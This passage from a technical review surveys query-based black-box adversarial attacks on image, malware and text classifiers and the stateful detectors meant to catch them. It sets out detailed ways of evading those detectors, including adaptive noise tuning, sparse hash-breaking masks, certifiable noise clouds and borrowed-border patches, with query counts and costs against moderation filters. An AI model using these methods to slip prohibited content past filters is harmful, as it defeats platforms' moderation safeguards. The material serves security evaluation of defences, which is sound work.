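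Attackers also have to choose the limits between which OARS searches. Feng and colleagues found suitable limits for each attack and data set in under 15 minutes, using about ten trial runs of about 100 queries each. This adds about 1,000 queries, or $1 to $1.50, once per data set. They ran these trials on classifiers they had trained themselves, but an attacker would have to run them on the real service or a good substitute.

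### When some queries cost far more than others

All of these figures give every query equal weight. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is unrealistic for classifiers that detect bad content such as nudity or malware. They call a query *flagged* if the classifier labels it as bad. For example, when a social network's classifier decides that an uploaded picture shows nudity, the network blocks the picture and may suspend the account. A classifier flags a picture because of what it seems to show, even if nobody has ever sent anything like it, whereas a collision in a query-history detector depends only on the similarity between pictures.

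They write the cost of an attack as

cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the small cost of any query and c_flagged is the additional cost of a flagged one. An attacker who wants to get a nude picture past the filter starts with a picture the classifier flags, and searches for a version that it doesn't. The search runs along the decision boundary, so at least half the queries fall on the flagged side. In tests on ImageNet, where the authors treated the original class as the bad one, HopSkipJump made 1,752 queries in the median run and 953 of them were flagged. For Boundary it was 3,843 of 4,555. The most economical attack they tested was RayS, a label-only search that flips the sign of the change in rectangular blocks of pixels. It needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged.

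Debenedetti and colleagues estimated c_flagged from published moderation rules. Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and it let users upload 1,000 photos to an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these rules, they guessed that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one if the attacker's main expense is new accounts.

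They then ran RayS on 200 images against a commercial nudity detector. The median attack took 225 queries, which would cost about 34 cents at Google's price, but the detector flagged 172 of them. On a platform that restricts accounts after seven violations, the attacker would need 25 accounts for one image.

Nobody has counted flagged queries for OARS, but the effect could be large. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, attacks that use class probabilities usually start from the original image, so nearly all of their queries are flagged until they succeed. If that holds for NES with OARS, its 1,540 queries on CIFAR-10 would use up 220 accounts at seven violations each. This is an upper estimate, because some queries may be classified as harmless before the attack reaches its target class. NES looks like the best attack in the tables above and costs about $2 in fees, but it might be one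 of the worst on a moderated platform. Debenedetti and colleagues also doubt that a security filter would return probabilities at all.

An attacker can reduce the number of flagged queries, but the obvious method makes collisions more likely. Suppose the attacker has an image that passes the filter and wants to find where the filter starts flagging images on the line from it to the original. A binary search with a precision of one thousandth takes about ten queries, of which about five are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues instead move from the passing image towards the original in small equal steps and stop at the first flagged query. This takes up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. A compromise is to take about 32 large steps, go back one, and then take about 32 small ones, which produces two flagged queries and at most about 63 in total.

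With this change and searches that stop early when a direction is already good enough, RayS needed 79 flagged queries on the commercial detector instead of 172. Its total rose from 225 to 311 queries, but the number of accounts it needed fell from 25 to 12. The same idea works less well for attacks under an ℓ2 limit. A version of HopSkipJump reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but made about 1,400 times as many ordinary ones. Based on the published figures, this version saves money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as an ordinary one.

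Debenedetti and colleagues left query-history detectors out of their analysis, and their step-by-step search would do badly against one. If each step is a thousandth of the line, no pixel value changes by more than about a quarter of a level between consecutive queries, and Blacklight easily matches images that close. Because OARS needs its queries far apart while the step-by-step search needs them close together, a platform that both penalises flagged content and compares queries would force the attacker to accept more flagged queries to get fewer matches, or the reverse. None of the experiments above tests this combination.

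Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) argue in *Rewriting the Budget* that ordinary queries also count toward an attack's cost. In their example, 100 flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, while a million ordinary queries would use up about 400, because each account can post only 2,400 times a day. Their search divides the remaining interval in the ratio 1 to c, where c is the relative cost of a flagged query. This is a binary search when c is 1 and becomes the step-by-step search when c is very large. At c = 1,000, a binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as theirs.

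Salmani and colleagues also change the gradient estimate. They move the centre of the noisy copies from the boundary a little way into the safe region, so that fewer copies are flagged, and give the flagged answers more weight to compensate. In some settings, they report total costs up to 40% lower than those of earlier attacks. Moving the centre does not require the copies to be closer together, so it should be easier to combine with OARS than the step-by-step search.

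Even the reduced counts may be too high for a monitored system. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert a defender, who may respond with rate limits, block lists or human review.

A service could also deter collisions by counting rejections against an account. This would penalize an OARS attacker for the rejections that guide the tuning. Feng and colleagues report the total number of queries per attack, but not how many were rejected. The number may be small for NES against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where the tuning search probably meets no rejections.

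### Malware and text

Against IIoT-SDA, full OARS succeeded on 97% to 100% of malware programs with every attack except Boundary, which succeeded on 30%. HopSkipJump and QEBA went from 0% to 100%, averaging 985 and 675 queries. These counts are much lower than on ImageNet, but the task is also easier. The classifier has only two classes, so reaching a chosen wrong class is no harder than reaching any wrong class, and the distortion limit is four times looser.

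The detector did little to stop SurFree in this test. SurFree succeeded on 91% of programs without any adaptation, and OARS raised this to 98% while more than doubling the queries from 210 to 455. Changing the bytes of a real program can stop it from running, but Feng and colleagues report only whether the attack fooled the classifier, not whether the altered programs still ran.

For text, they first tested Blacklight against TextFooler, an attack that removes one word at a time to find which words matter most to the classifier, then tries synonyms for those words. Blacklight can check text by turning it into a list of numbers and hashing the list. On 100 samples, it cut TextFooler's success rate against a language classifier from 100% to 0%, confirming a claim by Blacklight's designers.

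The text version of OARS, which tunes edit distance, succeeded on 78% of samples and changed 20% of the words on average, or about 40 words in a 200-word film review. A reader would notice these edits, unlike pixel changes within the usual limits, which are hard to see. Some of the edits could also change what the text means. The authors call the result preliminary. It is good evidence that the detector leaks its threshold for text as well, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could use the leak to produce text that passes for the original.

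### Does anyone run such a detector?

In every test of OARS described here, the researchers ran their own copy of a detector in front of a classifier they also controlled. None of the papers discussed so far names a provider that has confirmed using a query-history detector. Debenedetti and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their analysis could be extended to such defences "if such defenses were adopted", whereas they assumed that security filters ban users who send a lot of flagged content.

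The test on the commercial nudity detector is weak evidence about one provider. RayS sends many similar pictures and still found adversarial examples, so whatever protection that service had in 2023 did not stop a run of near-duplicates. The price estimates above therefore combine query counts from laboratory copies with the public prices of services that may have no query-history detector.

The same test suggests that laboratory results may overstate how well attacks work in general. Real services accept images with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, while many attacks rely on changes far smaller than one level. On the commercial detector, RayS needed changes of up to 32 levels per pixel value to fool the service on half the images, compared with 8 in the laboratory tests. Debenedetti and colleagues think rounding is the likely cause. OARS spaces its noisy queries several levels apart,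 so rounding should distort its gradient estimates less, but nobody has tested it against a commercial service.

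## Can the defender fix the problem by changing the detector's settings?

OARS finds how far apart queries must be to avoid detection and spaces them to match. A defender could respond by requiring more distance between queries, measuring similarity differently, running two detectors together, or hiding the rejections that the attack learns from. Feng and colleagues discussed all four changes and tested the first three, mostly on CIFAR-10.

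### A stricter threshold

Blacklight measures the distance between two fingerprints as the share of hashes they don't have in common. By default, two images collide if that distance is at most 0.5, which means they share at least 25 of their 50 hashes. Raising the threshold to 0.7 makes the detector stricter, because sharing about 15 hashes is then enough for a collision.

Blacklight's designers, Li and colleagues, had already tried a stricter threshold. When they raised the attackers' distortion limit from 0.05 to 0.15, Blacklight detected only 75% of Boundary runs and 55% of HopSkipJump runs. The stricter threshold raised these rates to 100% and 70%, but it also raised the false positive rate on ordinary images from 0.0% to 0.74%, which they considered a minor drawback.

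Those attackers did not adapt to the detector. The stricter threshold helped much less against OARS. Feng and colleagues found that every attack still succeeded on more than 63% of images, compared with at least 81% at the default threshold. The false positive rate on about a million small photographs rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. If the service received 300 million images a day, it would refuse 2.7 million harmless images daily instead of 600,000.

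Feng and colleagues also plotted the distances between attack queries at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The distances grew with the threshold, because the attacker's tuning search finds the spacing needed to avoid detection at each setting.

By the same rough arithmetic as in the earlier example with two noisy copies, the stricter threshold only raises the noise spread at which copies stop matching from about 0.006 to about 0.010 on the 0-to-1 scale. Copies share half their windows at the first spread and 30% at the second. The OARS version of NES never uses a spread below 0.05 on CIFAR-10. At that spread, hardly any windows still match, so no threshold could tell the copies from unrelated pictures. The stricter threshold probably hinders the attack mainly in the steps and boundary searches, where the distortion limit leaves the attacker less room.

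### Bin widths and window lengths

The defender can also change how Blacklight builds its fingerprints. Feng and colleagues varied the length of the sliding window and the width of the bins used to group pixel values. Each time, they reset the threshold to keep the false positive rate at 0.2%.

Their results table labels each column with the window length followed by the bin width, but the two numbers appear to be the wrong way round. The column labelled (50, 20) repeats the main results for five of the six attacks, and the default settings are a window of 20 and bins of 50. The pattern of results also supports this reading. Narrower bins and longer windows make matches easier to break, and those are the columns in which QEBA and SurFree gained most. With the labels corrected, the success rates are these:

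| Attack | Default (bins 50, window 20) | Bins 20 | Bins 100 | Window 10 | Window 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 97% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Square | 93% | 93% | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 88% | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| QEBA | 86% | 100% | 96% | 95% | 100% |
| SurFree | 81% | 99% | 81% | 80% | 97% |
| Boundary | 98% | 94% | 99% | 99% | 89% |

No setting lowered any attack's success rate below 80%. The largest drop was nine points, for the Boundary attack with the longer window. Its successful runs then took about 1,800 queries instead of 3,300. Wider bins and shorter windows force the attacker to add more noise to break a match, but they also make unrelated pictures look more alike. The defender then has to tighten the threshold to keep the same false positive rate, which probably cancels most of the gain.

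### Other hashes, and two detectors at once

Feng and colleagues next replaced Blacklight's fingerprints with two widely used perceptual hashes, PHash and Facebook's PDQ, which give similar values for pictures that look alike. NES with OARS still succeeded on 99% of images against PHash and 96% against PDQ, even though one might expect perceptual hashes to tolerate noise better than Blacklight's exact hashes. The paper gives no false positive rates for the two versions.

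Combining detectors is another option. Feng and colleagues put Blacklight and PIHA in front of the same CIFAR-10 classifier and ran OARS without changing it:

| Attack | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| HopSkipJump | 82% | 76% | 67% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary | 98% | 90% | 89% |

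Against each attack, the pair performed about as well as the better of the two detectors. The largest additional gain was nine points, against HopSkipJump. This is expected from the tuning search, because OARS's only feedback is whether the service refused a query. It therefore finds the smallest spacing that passes both detectors, which is usually close to the spacing needed to pass the stricter one alone.

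Combining detectors also adds false positives. If the service refuses a query whenever either detector flags it, the combined false-positive rate is between the higher of the two detectors' rates and their sum. Feng and colleagues note the increase but do not measure it.

### Random answers instead of rejections

The attacker can still see each rejection after any of these repairs. The service could instead answer a colliding query with a random label or with probabilities with added noise, so that the attacker could not read the detector's decision directly from the response. Li and colleagues considered misleading answers for Blacklight but decided against them, because the service would need more computation and record-keeping and would have to avoid giving an attacker valid answers by mistake.

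Feng and colleagues argue that an attacker could still recognise random answers from their distribution. Suppose an attacker submits 20 slightly noisy copies of a dog picture to a ten-class classifier. Nearly all genuine answers would be "dog", but a random label would be wrong 90% of the time. If nine of the 20 answers are not "dog", about ten of the copies probably collided. The attacker can use this estimate in the tuning search instead of the share of refusals.

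Random answers would do more harm to resampling. The attacker can estimate how many answers in a batch are random but cannot easily tell which ones, so does not know which queries to replace. This might hurt attacks such as SurFree, which owe much of their success to resampling. An attacker could compensate by tuning until collisions almost disappear, but this would require spacing queries further apart. Feng and colleagues did not test random answers, so it is unknown how much these would slow OARS.

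They also point out a more basic problem. If an attacker submits the same picture twice, the second copy collides and gets a random label. On a ten-class task that label is wrong nine times out of ten, so the attacker usually has a misclassified image after two queries, without changing a pixel. An attacker who wants a particular wrong class has a better than even chance of getting it within seven repeats.

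A picture that gets the wrong label at random does not reliably fool the classifier, because its next submission may get a different label. But one wrong label is enough for an attacker if the service acts on each answer immediately. For example, if a filter sorts uploads into "allowed" and "banned" and picks a random label for each collision, a banned picture gets through half the time when someone uploads it again.

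Rejecting a query avoids the problem because a refusal is not a classification. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), which evaluates a range of defences against black-box attacks, treats a refusal as an extra "null" label and counts an attack as successful only if the answer is wrong and not null. Under that rule, an attacker gains nothing from a query that the detector catches.

A service could avoid giving the attacker a misclassification by returning the model's actual winning class and adding noise only to the probabilities. But attacks such as HopSkipJump and QEBA use only the winning class, so they would get the model's actual answers to all their colliding queries and could proceed as if there were no detector.

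Random labels would also be worse for honest customers than refusals. A customer whose query the detector wrongly refuses knows that something went wrong and can try again or complain, but one who gets a random label may believe it.

### A limit on detection at a given false positive rate

Particular settings failed in the experiments, but a better choice of features and threshold might work. In a 2023 workshop paper, Hooda and colleagues tried to find a limit that applies to a whole class of detectors.

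The analysis compares two probabilities. The *detection rate* is the chance that the detector matches an ordinary image x with a copy x + δ, where δ is Gaussian noise with spread β on each value. The *false positive rate*, α, is the chance that it matches two unrelated ordinary images. The detector matches two images if the distance between their features is at most τ. As described earlier, the analysis assumes that the distance between two images' features is always between K_L and K_U times the distance between the images.

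The limit follows in four steps:

1. The features of x and x + δ are at least K_L‖δ‖ apart, so the detector can match the two only if the noise is no longer than τ/K_L.
2. Any two ordinary images less than τ/K_U apart always match. The false positive rate is therefore at least the share of ordinary pairs that lie this close together.
3. Let M be the average distance between two ordinary images. By Markov's inequality, a general rule about averages, at most a share M/t of all pairs can be further than t apart. It follows that α ≥ 1 − K_U·M/τ, which rearranges to τ ≤ K_U·M/(1 − α).
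4. Putting this threshold into the first step gives

detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), with R = (K_U/K_L) · M/(1 − α)

The right-hand side is the probability that a random noise vector has length at most R. The paper expresses it using gamma functions, which give the distribution of a Gaussian vector's length. For an image with d values, that length is nearly always close to β√d.

The limit is therefore lower when the attacker adds more noise, and higher when ordinary images lie farther apart, the defender accepts more false positives, or the feature extractor stretches distances more unevenly.

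### Putting numbers in

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072 values. If unrelated images differ by a root mean square of 0.3 per value on the 0-to-1 scale, then M is 0.3 × √3,072, or about 16.6. If the extractor also preserves distances exactly, so that K_U/K_L = 1, and the false positive rate is 0.2%, the bound allows a detection rate of up to 99.8% at a noise spread of 0.29, 56% at 0.30 and about 1% at 0.31. The bound drops this abruptly because the length of the noise in 3,072 dimensions varies by only about 1%.

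Changing one assumption at a time moves the point at which the bound falls to about half:

| Change | Noise spread at which the bound is about 50% |
|---|---|
| None | 0.301 |
| False positive rate 0.9% instead of 0.2% | 0.303 |
| False positive rate 10% | 0.333 |
| Ordinary images half as far apart | 0.150 |
| K_U/K_L = 2 | 0.601 |

Accepting 4.5 times as many false positives raises the limit by less than 1%. The spacing of ordinary images and the ratio K_U/K_L affect the limit far more, and the defender can choose only the ratio.

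The drop occurs at a spread of 0.30, which is far more noise than attackers need. By the rough calculation above, noisy copies stop matching under Blacklight's default settings at a spread of about 0.006, and NES still works at 0.05 or more. At both levels, the theorem permits a detector that catches practically every noisy copy with very few false positives. The theorem therefore does not explain why OARS works or rule out a better detector.

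The theorem's bound is loose partly because it relies on Markov's inequality, which uses only the average distance between images. To keep false positives low, the defender has to set the threshold based on the closest pairs. For example, Chen and colleagues needed a threshold of 5.07 to keep the false positive rate at 0.1% when they used plain pixel distance, for which K_U/K_L is 1. With M at 16.6, the theorem would allow a threshold more than three times as high.

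### What the measurements add

Hooda and colleagues also measured the trade-off directly by varying the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA on a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from. They estimated detection rates by adding noise to 100 images. For both detectors, catching more noisy copies always meant flagging more ordinary images. On TinyImages, PIHA reached higher detection rates than Blacklight.

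They then tested whether K_U/K_L predicts which detector is better. They made 10,000 pairs, each an ImageNet picture and a noisy copy with β = 0.01, and for each pair divided the distance between the features by the distance between the images. This quotient varied more for PIHA, which suggests a larger K_U/K_L and therefore a higher limit. PIHA did detect more noisy copies at the same false positive rate.

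This agreement is weak support for the theory. The comparison covers only two detectors, and a higher limit does not mean that a detector comes closer to it. The proof also applies K_U to pairs of ordinary images, but the experiment estimated both constants from noisy copies. PIHA's advantage did not hold against adaptive attacks. In Feng and colleagues' ImageNet tests, five of the six OARS attacks succeeded more often against PIHA than against Blacklight.

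Measurements of attack convergence are more useful to a defender because they show how much noise an attack can tolerate. An attacker who spreads queries out to avoid detection gets less useful gradients and makes slower progress. A detector works if evading it takes enough noise to make the gradient estimate useless. Blacklight falls far short of this for NES on CIFAR-10. Its default settings stop matching noisy copies at a spread of about 0.006, while NES with OARS uses a spread of at least 0.05 and still succeeds on 99% of images.

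The convergence theorem of Hooda and colleagues fails for very small noise, so it can't be used to find the point at which a gradient estimate becomes useless. For example, with 100 noise patterns of spread 0.01, the theorem implies that the estimate almost certainly has nearly the same length as the true gradient. But under the paper's definition of the estimate, its length would be about 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 times the true length.

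### What the bound does not cover

The false positive rate in the theorem is for a single pair of images, but a real detector compares each query with everything in its store. Suppose matches are independent and any two ordinary images have a 0.2% chance of matching. A detector with only 1,000 stored images would then flag about 86% of harmless queries. To flag only 0.2% of them with a million stored images, the detector would need a false positive rate of about two in a billion per pair. At rates this low, the term 1/(1 − α) is practically 1, and the trade-off disappears from the formula.

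The assumption about distances also fails for the detectors described earlier. If two different images can have identical features, K_L must be zero, and the bound no longer limits the detection rate. Blacklight and PIHA both round their inputs, so many different images get the same features. OSD's encoder is continuous, but any continuous function that maps 3,072 numbers to 256 gives some different images the same encoding. Hooda and colleagues estimated the constants from samples because, as they acknowledge, Blacklight and PIHA are not continuous.

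The theorem also covers only Gaussian noise around a fixed image. It does not cover the steps an attacker takes between gradient estimates, searches along the line between two images, or the blocks of pixels that Square changes. An attacker who knows what the detector measures could choose changes that disturb the detector's features much more than random noise of the same size.

Finally, the theorem assumes that a detector compares a new query with one stored query at a time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) objects to this kind of detector because harmless queries are sometimes unexpectedly similar and attackers can tune their queries to stay just outside a fixed threshold. The theorem would not cover a detector that also used the order of the queries or the classifier's answers to them.

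## Can an attacker evade the similarity check without probing it?

The tuning search in OARS works only if the detector accepts some of the attacker's queries. AdvQDet, a 2024 detector that compares images with a learned encoder, accepts almost none. In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) ran the OARS version of Square against it. AdvQDet accepted only the first three of 700 queries, and the attack never succeeded. An attacker can instead choose in advance a change that the detector is likely to miss.

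### What a detector means to measure and what it computes

A detector's designers want to know whether two images are versions of the same picture. A thorough comparison that allows for shifts, crops and changed backgrounds takes too long to repeat for every stored query, so detectors use a fast substitute, such as counting matching hashes. Lee and colleagues call the thorough comparison the intended similarity function and the substitute the approximated one. An attacker only has to make queries that the substitute scores as different.

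They define the intended distance between images x and y as the smallest distance between any window of x and any window of y:

D(x, y) = min d(x′, y′), over all windows x′ of x and y′ of y

The approximated distance D̃ is the same minimum, taken over a random sample of windows from each image. A pair of images (x, x′) is an *(ε, δ)-adversarial example on the metric* if D(x, x′) ≤ ε but D̃(x, x′) ≥ δ. The images are close by the intended measure, D, but far apart by the one the detector computes, D̃. The wider an attacker can make the gap δ − ε, the weaker the approximation.

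Lee and colleagues also estimate how often the sample misses every closely matching window. If α of N windows match and the detector samples r of them, the chance is about

(N/(N − r))^(−α)

On CIFAR-10, Blacklight samples 50 of an image's 3,053 windows. The chance that the sample includes no matching window is 19% if 100 windows match and 85% if ten do. An attacker can therefore give a nearly unchanged image a different fingerprint by altering it so that most of its windows no longer match.

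The definitions fit Blacklight only loosely. Under them, two unrelated photographs have an intended distance of zero if both contain the same strip of white sky. The intended distance is also based only on the closest pair of windows, whereas Blacklight requires 26 of 50 to match. The general point still holds, because two nearly identical pictures can fail Blacklight's test for exact matches.

### A sparse mask against Blacklight

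A hash changes completely if one value in its window moves to another bin. Lee and colleagues use this by dividing the row of pixel values into blocks as long as Blacklight's window, then moving one random value in each block up or down by a full bin width (50 levels). Blacklight's secret salt shifts the bin edges, but a value that moves by a full bin width lands in a different bin wherever the edges are. A secret hash value also determines which windows Blacklight samples, but this doesn't help much if most windows have changed.

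A 20-value window that straddles two blocks stays unchanged if the altered value in the first block falls before the window and the altered value in the second falls after it. Averaged over all positions, this happens to about one window in six. A masked copy therefore shares about 8 of its 50 hashes with the original, fewer than the 26 needed for a collision. Two copies with different masks share about 5% of their windows, or two or three hashes.

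The random positions matter because each query also has to differ from earlier masked queries. If the attacker always altered the same values and varied only the sign, two copies would share about half their windows, which is close to Blacklight's threshold.

The mask alters only one value in 20, so the change averages 2.5 levels across all values, but it uses up much of the distortion allowance. Each altered value moves by 0.196 on the 0-to-1 scale, about four times the usual ℓ∞ limit. The root-mean-square change is 0.044, just inside an ℓ2 limit of 0.05, which leaves room for a further change of only about 0.024 to fool the classifier. On ImageNet, where Blacklight's windows are 50 values long, the mask's root-mean-square change is 0.028, which leaves about 0.042. An attacker could also remove the mask for the final submission, since the unmasked image would share too few hashes with the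 masked ones to collide, but it would then have to fool the classifier without the mask.

Lee and colleagues added a new mask to each query of the Boundary attack and report that the modified attack evaded Blacklight at the detector's recommended settings. Their evidence is one adversarial image, printed beside the original and an example made with OARS. They don't report a success rate, query count or number of images tested.

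A success rate would matter here, because the mask also acts as noise on the classifier. In the blinding tests described earlier, noise of 0.01 halved the Boundary attack's success rate and noise of 0.05 stopped it. The mask's 0.044 is near the top of that range, although a classifier may react differently to a few large changes than to many small ones.

The attacker also has to know the bin width and the window length. Blacklight's defaults are public. Lee and colleagues say that trial and error can reveal other settings, so an attacker would still have to send some probing queries to a service with unusual settings. They also found that moving each value by half a bin width works about 65% of the time, which gives the attacker some room for error.

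Smoothing the image before taking the fingerprint should weaken the mask. A median filter, for example, replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes most isolated jumps. Lee and colleagues' detector instead relies on the wider bins and random rounding described earlier.

### Choosing larger noise in advance

An attacker can also evade Blacklight without knowing its bins or windows. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) ran the ordinary NES attack with more noise in *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, an early version of the OARS paper. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier behind Blacklight that had 91.7% accuracy when not under attack. The attack reduced its accuracy to 82.2% at the default noise of 0.001 and to 6.4% at 0.01. The attack's success rate on images that the classifier normally gets right therefore rose from about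 10% to 93%.

The next table shows accuracy under attack for several noise levels and versions of Blacklight. The strict and learned versions both use the threshold of 0.7 described earlier, but the learned version takes its hashes from a neural encoder instead of pixel windows. The experiments used 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images, with up to about 13,000 queries each.

| Noise | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strict | CIFAR-10, learned | ImageNet, default | ImageNet, strict | ImageNet, learned |
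|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.7% | 91.6% | 91.7% | 78.3% | 78.1% | 77.7% |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | – | – | 73.0% | – | – |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 80.0% | 76.4% | 23.0% | 37.0% | 72.0% |
| 0.01 | 6.4% | 76.8% | 75.0% | 28.0% | 31.0% | 75.0% |
| 0.05 | 6.8% | 68.0% | 60.8% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 68.0% |

On CIFAR-10 with the default detector, 89% of the queries in successful runs collided at a noise level of 0.005, but only 2.4% did at 0.01. This agrees with the earlier estimate that Blacklight stops matching noisy copies at a spread of about 0.006.

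No single noise level worked everywhere. On ImageNet, the default detector did worst at 0.005 and recovered somewhat at 0.05, where the noise probably made the gradient estimates less accurate. The strict threshold blocked the attack on most CIFAR-10 images but helped little on ImageNet, where only the learned encoder kept accuracy close to normal. At noise of 0.05, the noisy copies should have passed even the strict threshold, so the attack probably failed there because its steps of 0.01 still collided.

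These defences stopped working once the attacker could adjust to them. Feng and colleagues later used the detector's rejections to tune the noise and steps, the idea that became OARS. Against the strict version of Blacklight, they cut accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and 8% on ImageNet.

Larger noise also explains why Blacklight misses the *certifiable attack* of Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*. Most attacks look for one adversarial image. This one looks for a cloud of noisy images around a centre x′, of which at least a share p fool the classifier:

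P[f(x′ + noise) ≠ y] ≥ p

The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker picks a starting centre, either by using a publicly available network to find an image with very different features or by a binary search from a random start.
2. The attacker submits 50 noisy copies of the centre and counts the wrong labels. From this count, a standard statistical bound gives a minimum value for the share that fool the classifier.
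3. If the bound is high enough, the attacker moves the centre towards the original image, keeping the bound above p.
4. The attacker draws images from the final cloud. Each has at least probability p of fooling the classifier, without a query to check it.

In Hong and colleagues' test on 1,000 ImageNet images, Blacklight detected none of the attack's queries, though it caught at least 99.9% of the runs of every other attack they tried. Starting from the public network, the attack reduced accuracy from 67.9% to 1.4% with an average of 148 queries, and the binary search version reduced it to 0% with 603. Both versions used only labels.

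The noise in these tests had a spread of 0.025. By the same calculation as before, only about 4% of Blacklight's 20-value windows would survive this noise, and almost none of the 50-value windows it uses on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues expect existing detectors to flag the attack because it sends many similar inputs, but Hong and colleagues' measurements contradict that expectation for Blacklight. A detector that can still match images under this much noise might well catch the attack.

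The Blacklight tests used a weak guarantee, with p set at 10%. An attacker may need about ten draws from the cloud to get an image that works, and can only tell which one it is by submitting them. A stronger guarantee requires much more distortion, because the noise is part of the finished image. With p at 90% and noise of 0.1, the average ℓ2 distance on ImageNet was 41.8, or about 0.11 when scaled by image size, which is twice the limit used in most of the other experiments. The 148-query version averaged about 0.035 and the binary search about 0.085, so only the 148-query version was typically within the limit.

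### Changing frequencies instead of pixels

Two older attacks work on an image's frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that carry the overall shapes to fine ones that carry texture. Changing one wave pattern alters values across the whole image, so it can affect windows everywhere.

Mou, Zheng and colleagues presented FastDrop, an attack that deletes fine detail, in *A Few Seconds Can Change Everything* (2022). It divides the spectrum of a 224 × 224 image into 112 nested square rings and zeroes them, weakest first, querying the classifier as it goes, until the label changes. It then restores the rings in reverse order, keeping each restoration that leaves the image misclassified. The attack took 13 to 21 queries on average.

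Blacklight detected about 4% of these attacks on ImageNet, under 2% on a set of flower photographs and about 15% on STL-10, a set of smaller images. The attacks' small number of queries can't be the only reason for these low rates, because Blacklight usually catches ordinary attacks within two to eight queries. Each deletion must also have changed most of the windows. FastDrop needs only labels and accepts any wrong class. It also succeeded on every image against commercial services from Baidu and Tencent, with about ten queries on average, but nothing in the test indicates that either service compared queries with each other.

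The evidence for *frequency mixup* is less consistent. *F-Mixup*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from Blacklight's designers, proposed altering images in the frequency domain because people and neural networks respond differently to fine detail. The poster notes that natural images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Like FastDrop, the attack uses only the classifier's top label. Lee and colleagues cite a 2022 follow-up as having evaded Blacklight, but when they combined frequency mixup with HopSkipJump, Blacklight flagged 87% of the queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, compared with 100% and 98% for ordinary HopSkipJump. They tested only the first 50 queries of each attack, so the results don't show whether an attacker who continued could succeed using the 9% to 13% of queries that weren't flagged.

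### Borrowed borders

AdvQDet's encoder is much harder to fool with noise, because its designers trained it to give similar outputs for an image and its adversarial versions. Ali and colleagues' attack, *DazzlePatch*, changes what surrounds the picture instead:

1. The attacker cuts a square from the centre of the target image, 160 or 170 pixels wide out of 224, and pastes it into an unrelated photograph. The photograph supplies the borders.
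2. The attacker runs Square on the centre only, using many squares at once, and puts each new version in a different photograph.
3. When the classifier mislabels the combined image, the attacker continues, to make the wrong answer more confident.
4. After the last of 700 queries, the attacker puts the original borders back. The finished image then differs from the original only in the centre, within the ℓ∞ limit.

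The borders fill 42% to 49% of each query. Restoring them can bring back the correct label, so the attack builds up extra confidence. In one run against AdvQDet, DazzlePatch succeeded on 21.0% of images with that phase and 13.5% without it.

Ali and colleagues tested the attack on 200 ImageNet images against AdvQDet and QPA, the detector from *Query Provenance Analysis*, which links similar queries into graphs. They also ran Square with many squares at once but no borrowed borders. The success rates are cumulative over repeated runs with new random starts, and the distortion limit rises in the later runs:

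| Detector | Runs | Highest limit | DazzlePatch: success | DazzlePatch: queries flagged | Square: success | Square: queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQDet | 1 | 0.05 | 21.0% | 40.6% | 14.0% | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet | 10 | 0.05 | 39.0% | 54.7% | 24.5% | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet | 16 | 0.07 | 54.0% | 53.8% | 31.0% | 99.7% |
| AdvQDet | 22 | 0.09 | 75.5% | 53.0% | 49.0% | 99.7% |
| QPA | 1 | 0.05 | 34.5% | 2.6% | 59.5% | 17.2% |
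| QPA | 5 | 0.05 | 54.5% | 3.5% | 67.5% | 20.1% |
| QPA | 10 | 0.07 | 77.0% | 2.9% | 88.0% | 15.4% |
| QPA | 15 | 0.09 | 87.5% | 2.6% | 96.0% | 10.7% |

The borrowed borders got more queries past AdvQDet and raised the success rate. They also reduced detection by QPA, but Square did better without them. QPA already let through more than 80% of Square's queries, so the attacker gained little from the borrowed borders and still had to restore the original ones at the end.

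AdvQDet did hold the attack back at 0.05, the distortion limit its designers had used. Most of the successes at that limit came in the first few runs. The first run fooled the classifier on 42 images, and the next nine together added 36. The supplement to Ali and colleagues' paper shows that successes jumped each time the limit rose, with 14 more images in the first run at 0.07 and 20 more in the first run at 0.09. The headline figure of 75.5% therefore depends a good deal on a limit almost twice the original.

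Each new run also assumes that the detector has cleared its memory. The full series takes up to 15,400 queries per image, which would cost $15 to $23 at the prices given earlier. With daily resets, it would take about three weeks.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of borders. With random noise around the centre, AdvQDet flagged 99.6% of queries and the attack's success rate fell to 5%. It flagged 97% with enlarged CIFAR-10 images as borders, but only 45% with photographs from a large public collection. Ali and colleagues say the encoder responds little to meaningless patterns and mainly to the centre. They used 993 photographs of snowmobiles and snowploughs, whose similar backgrounds should have made detection easier, so a more varied collection might evade the detector more often.

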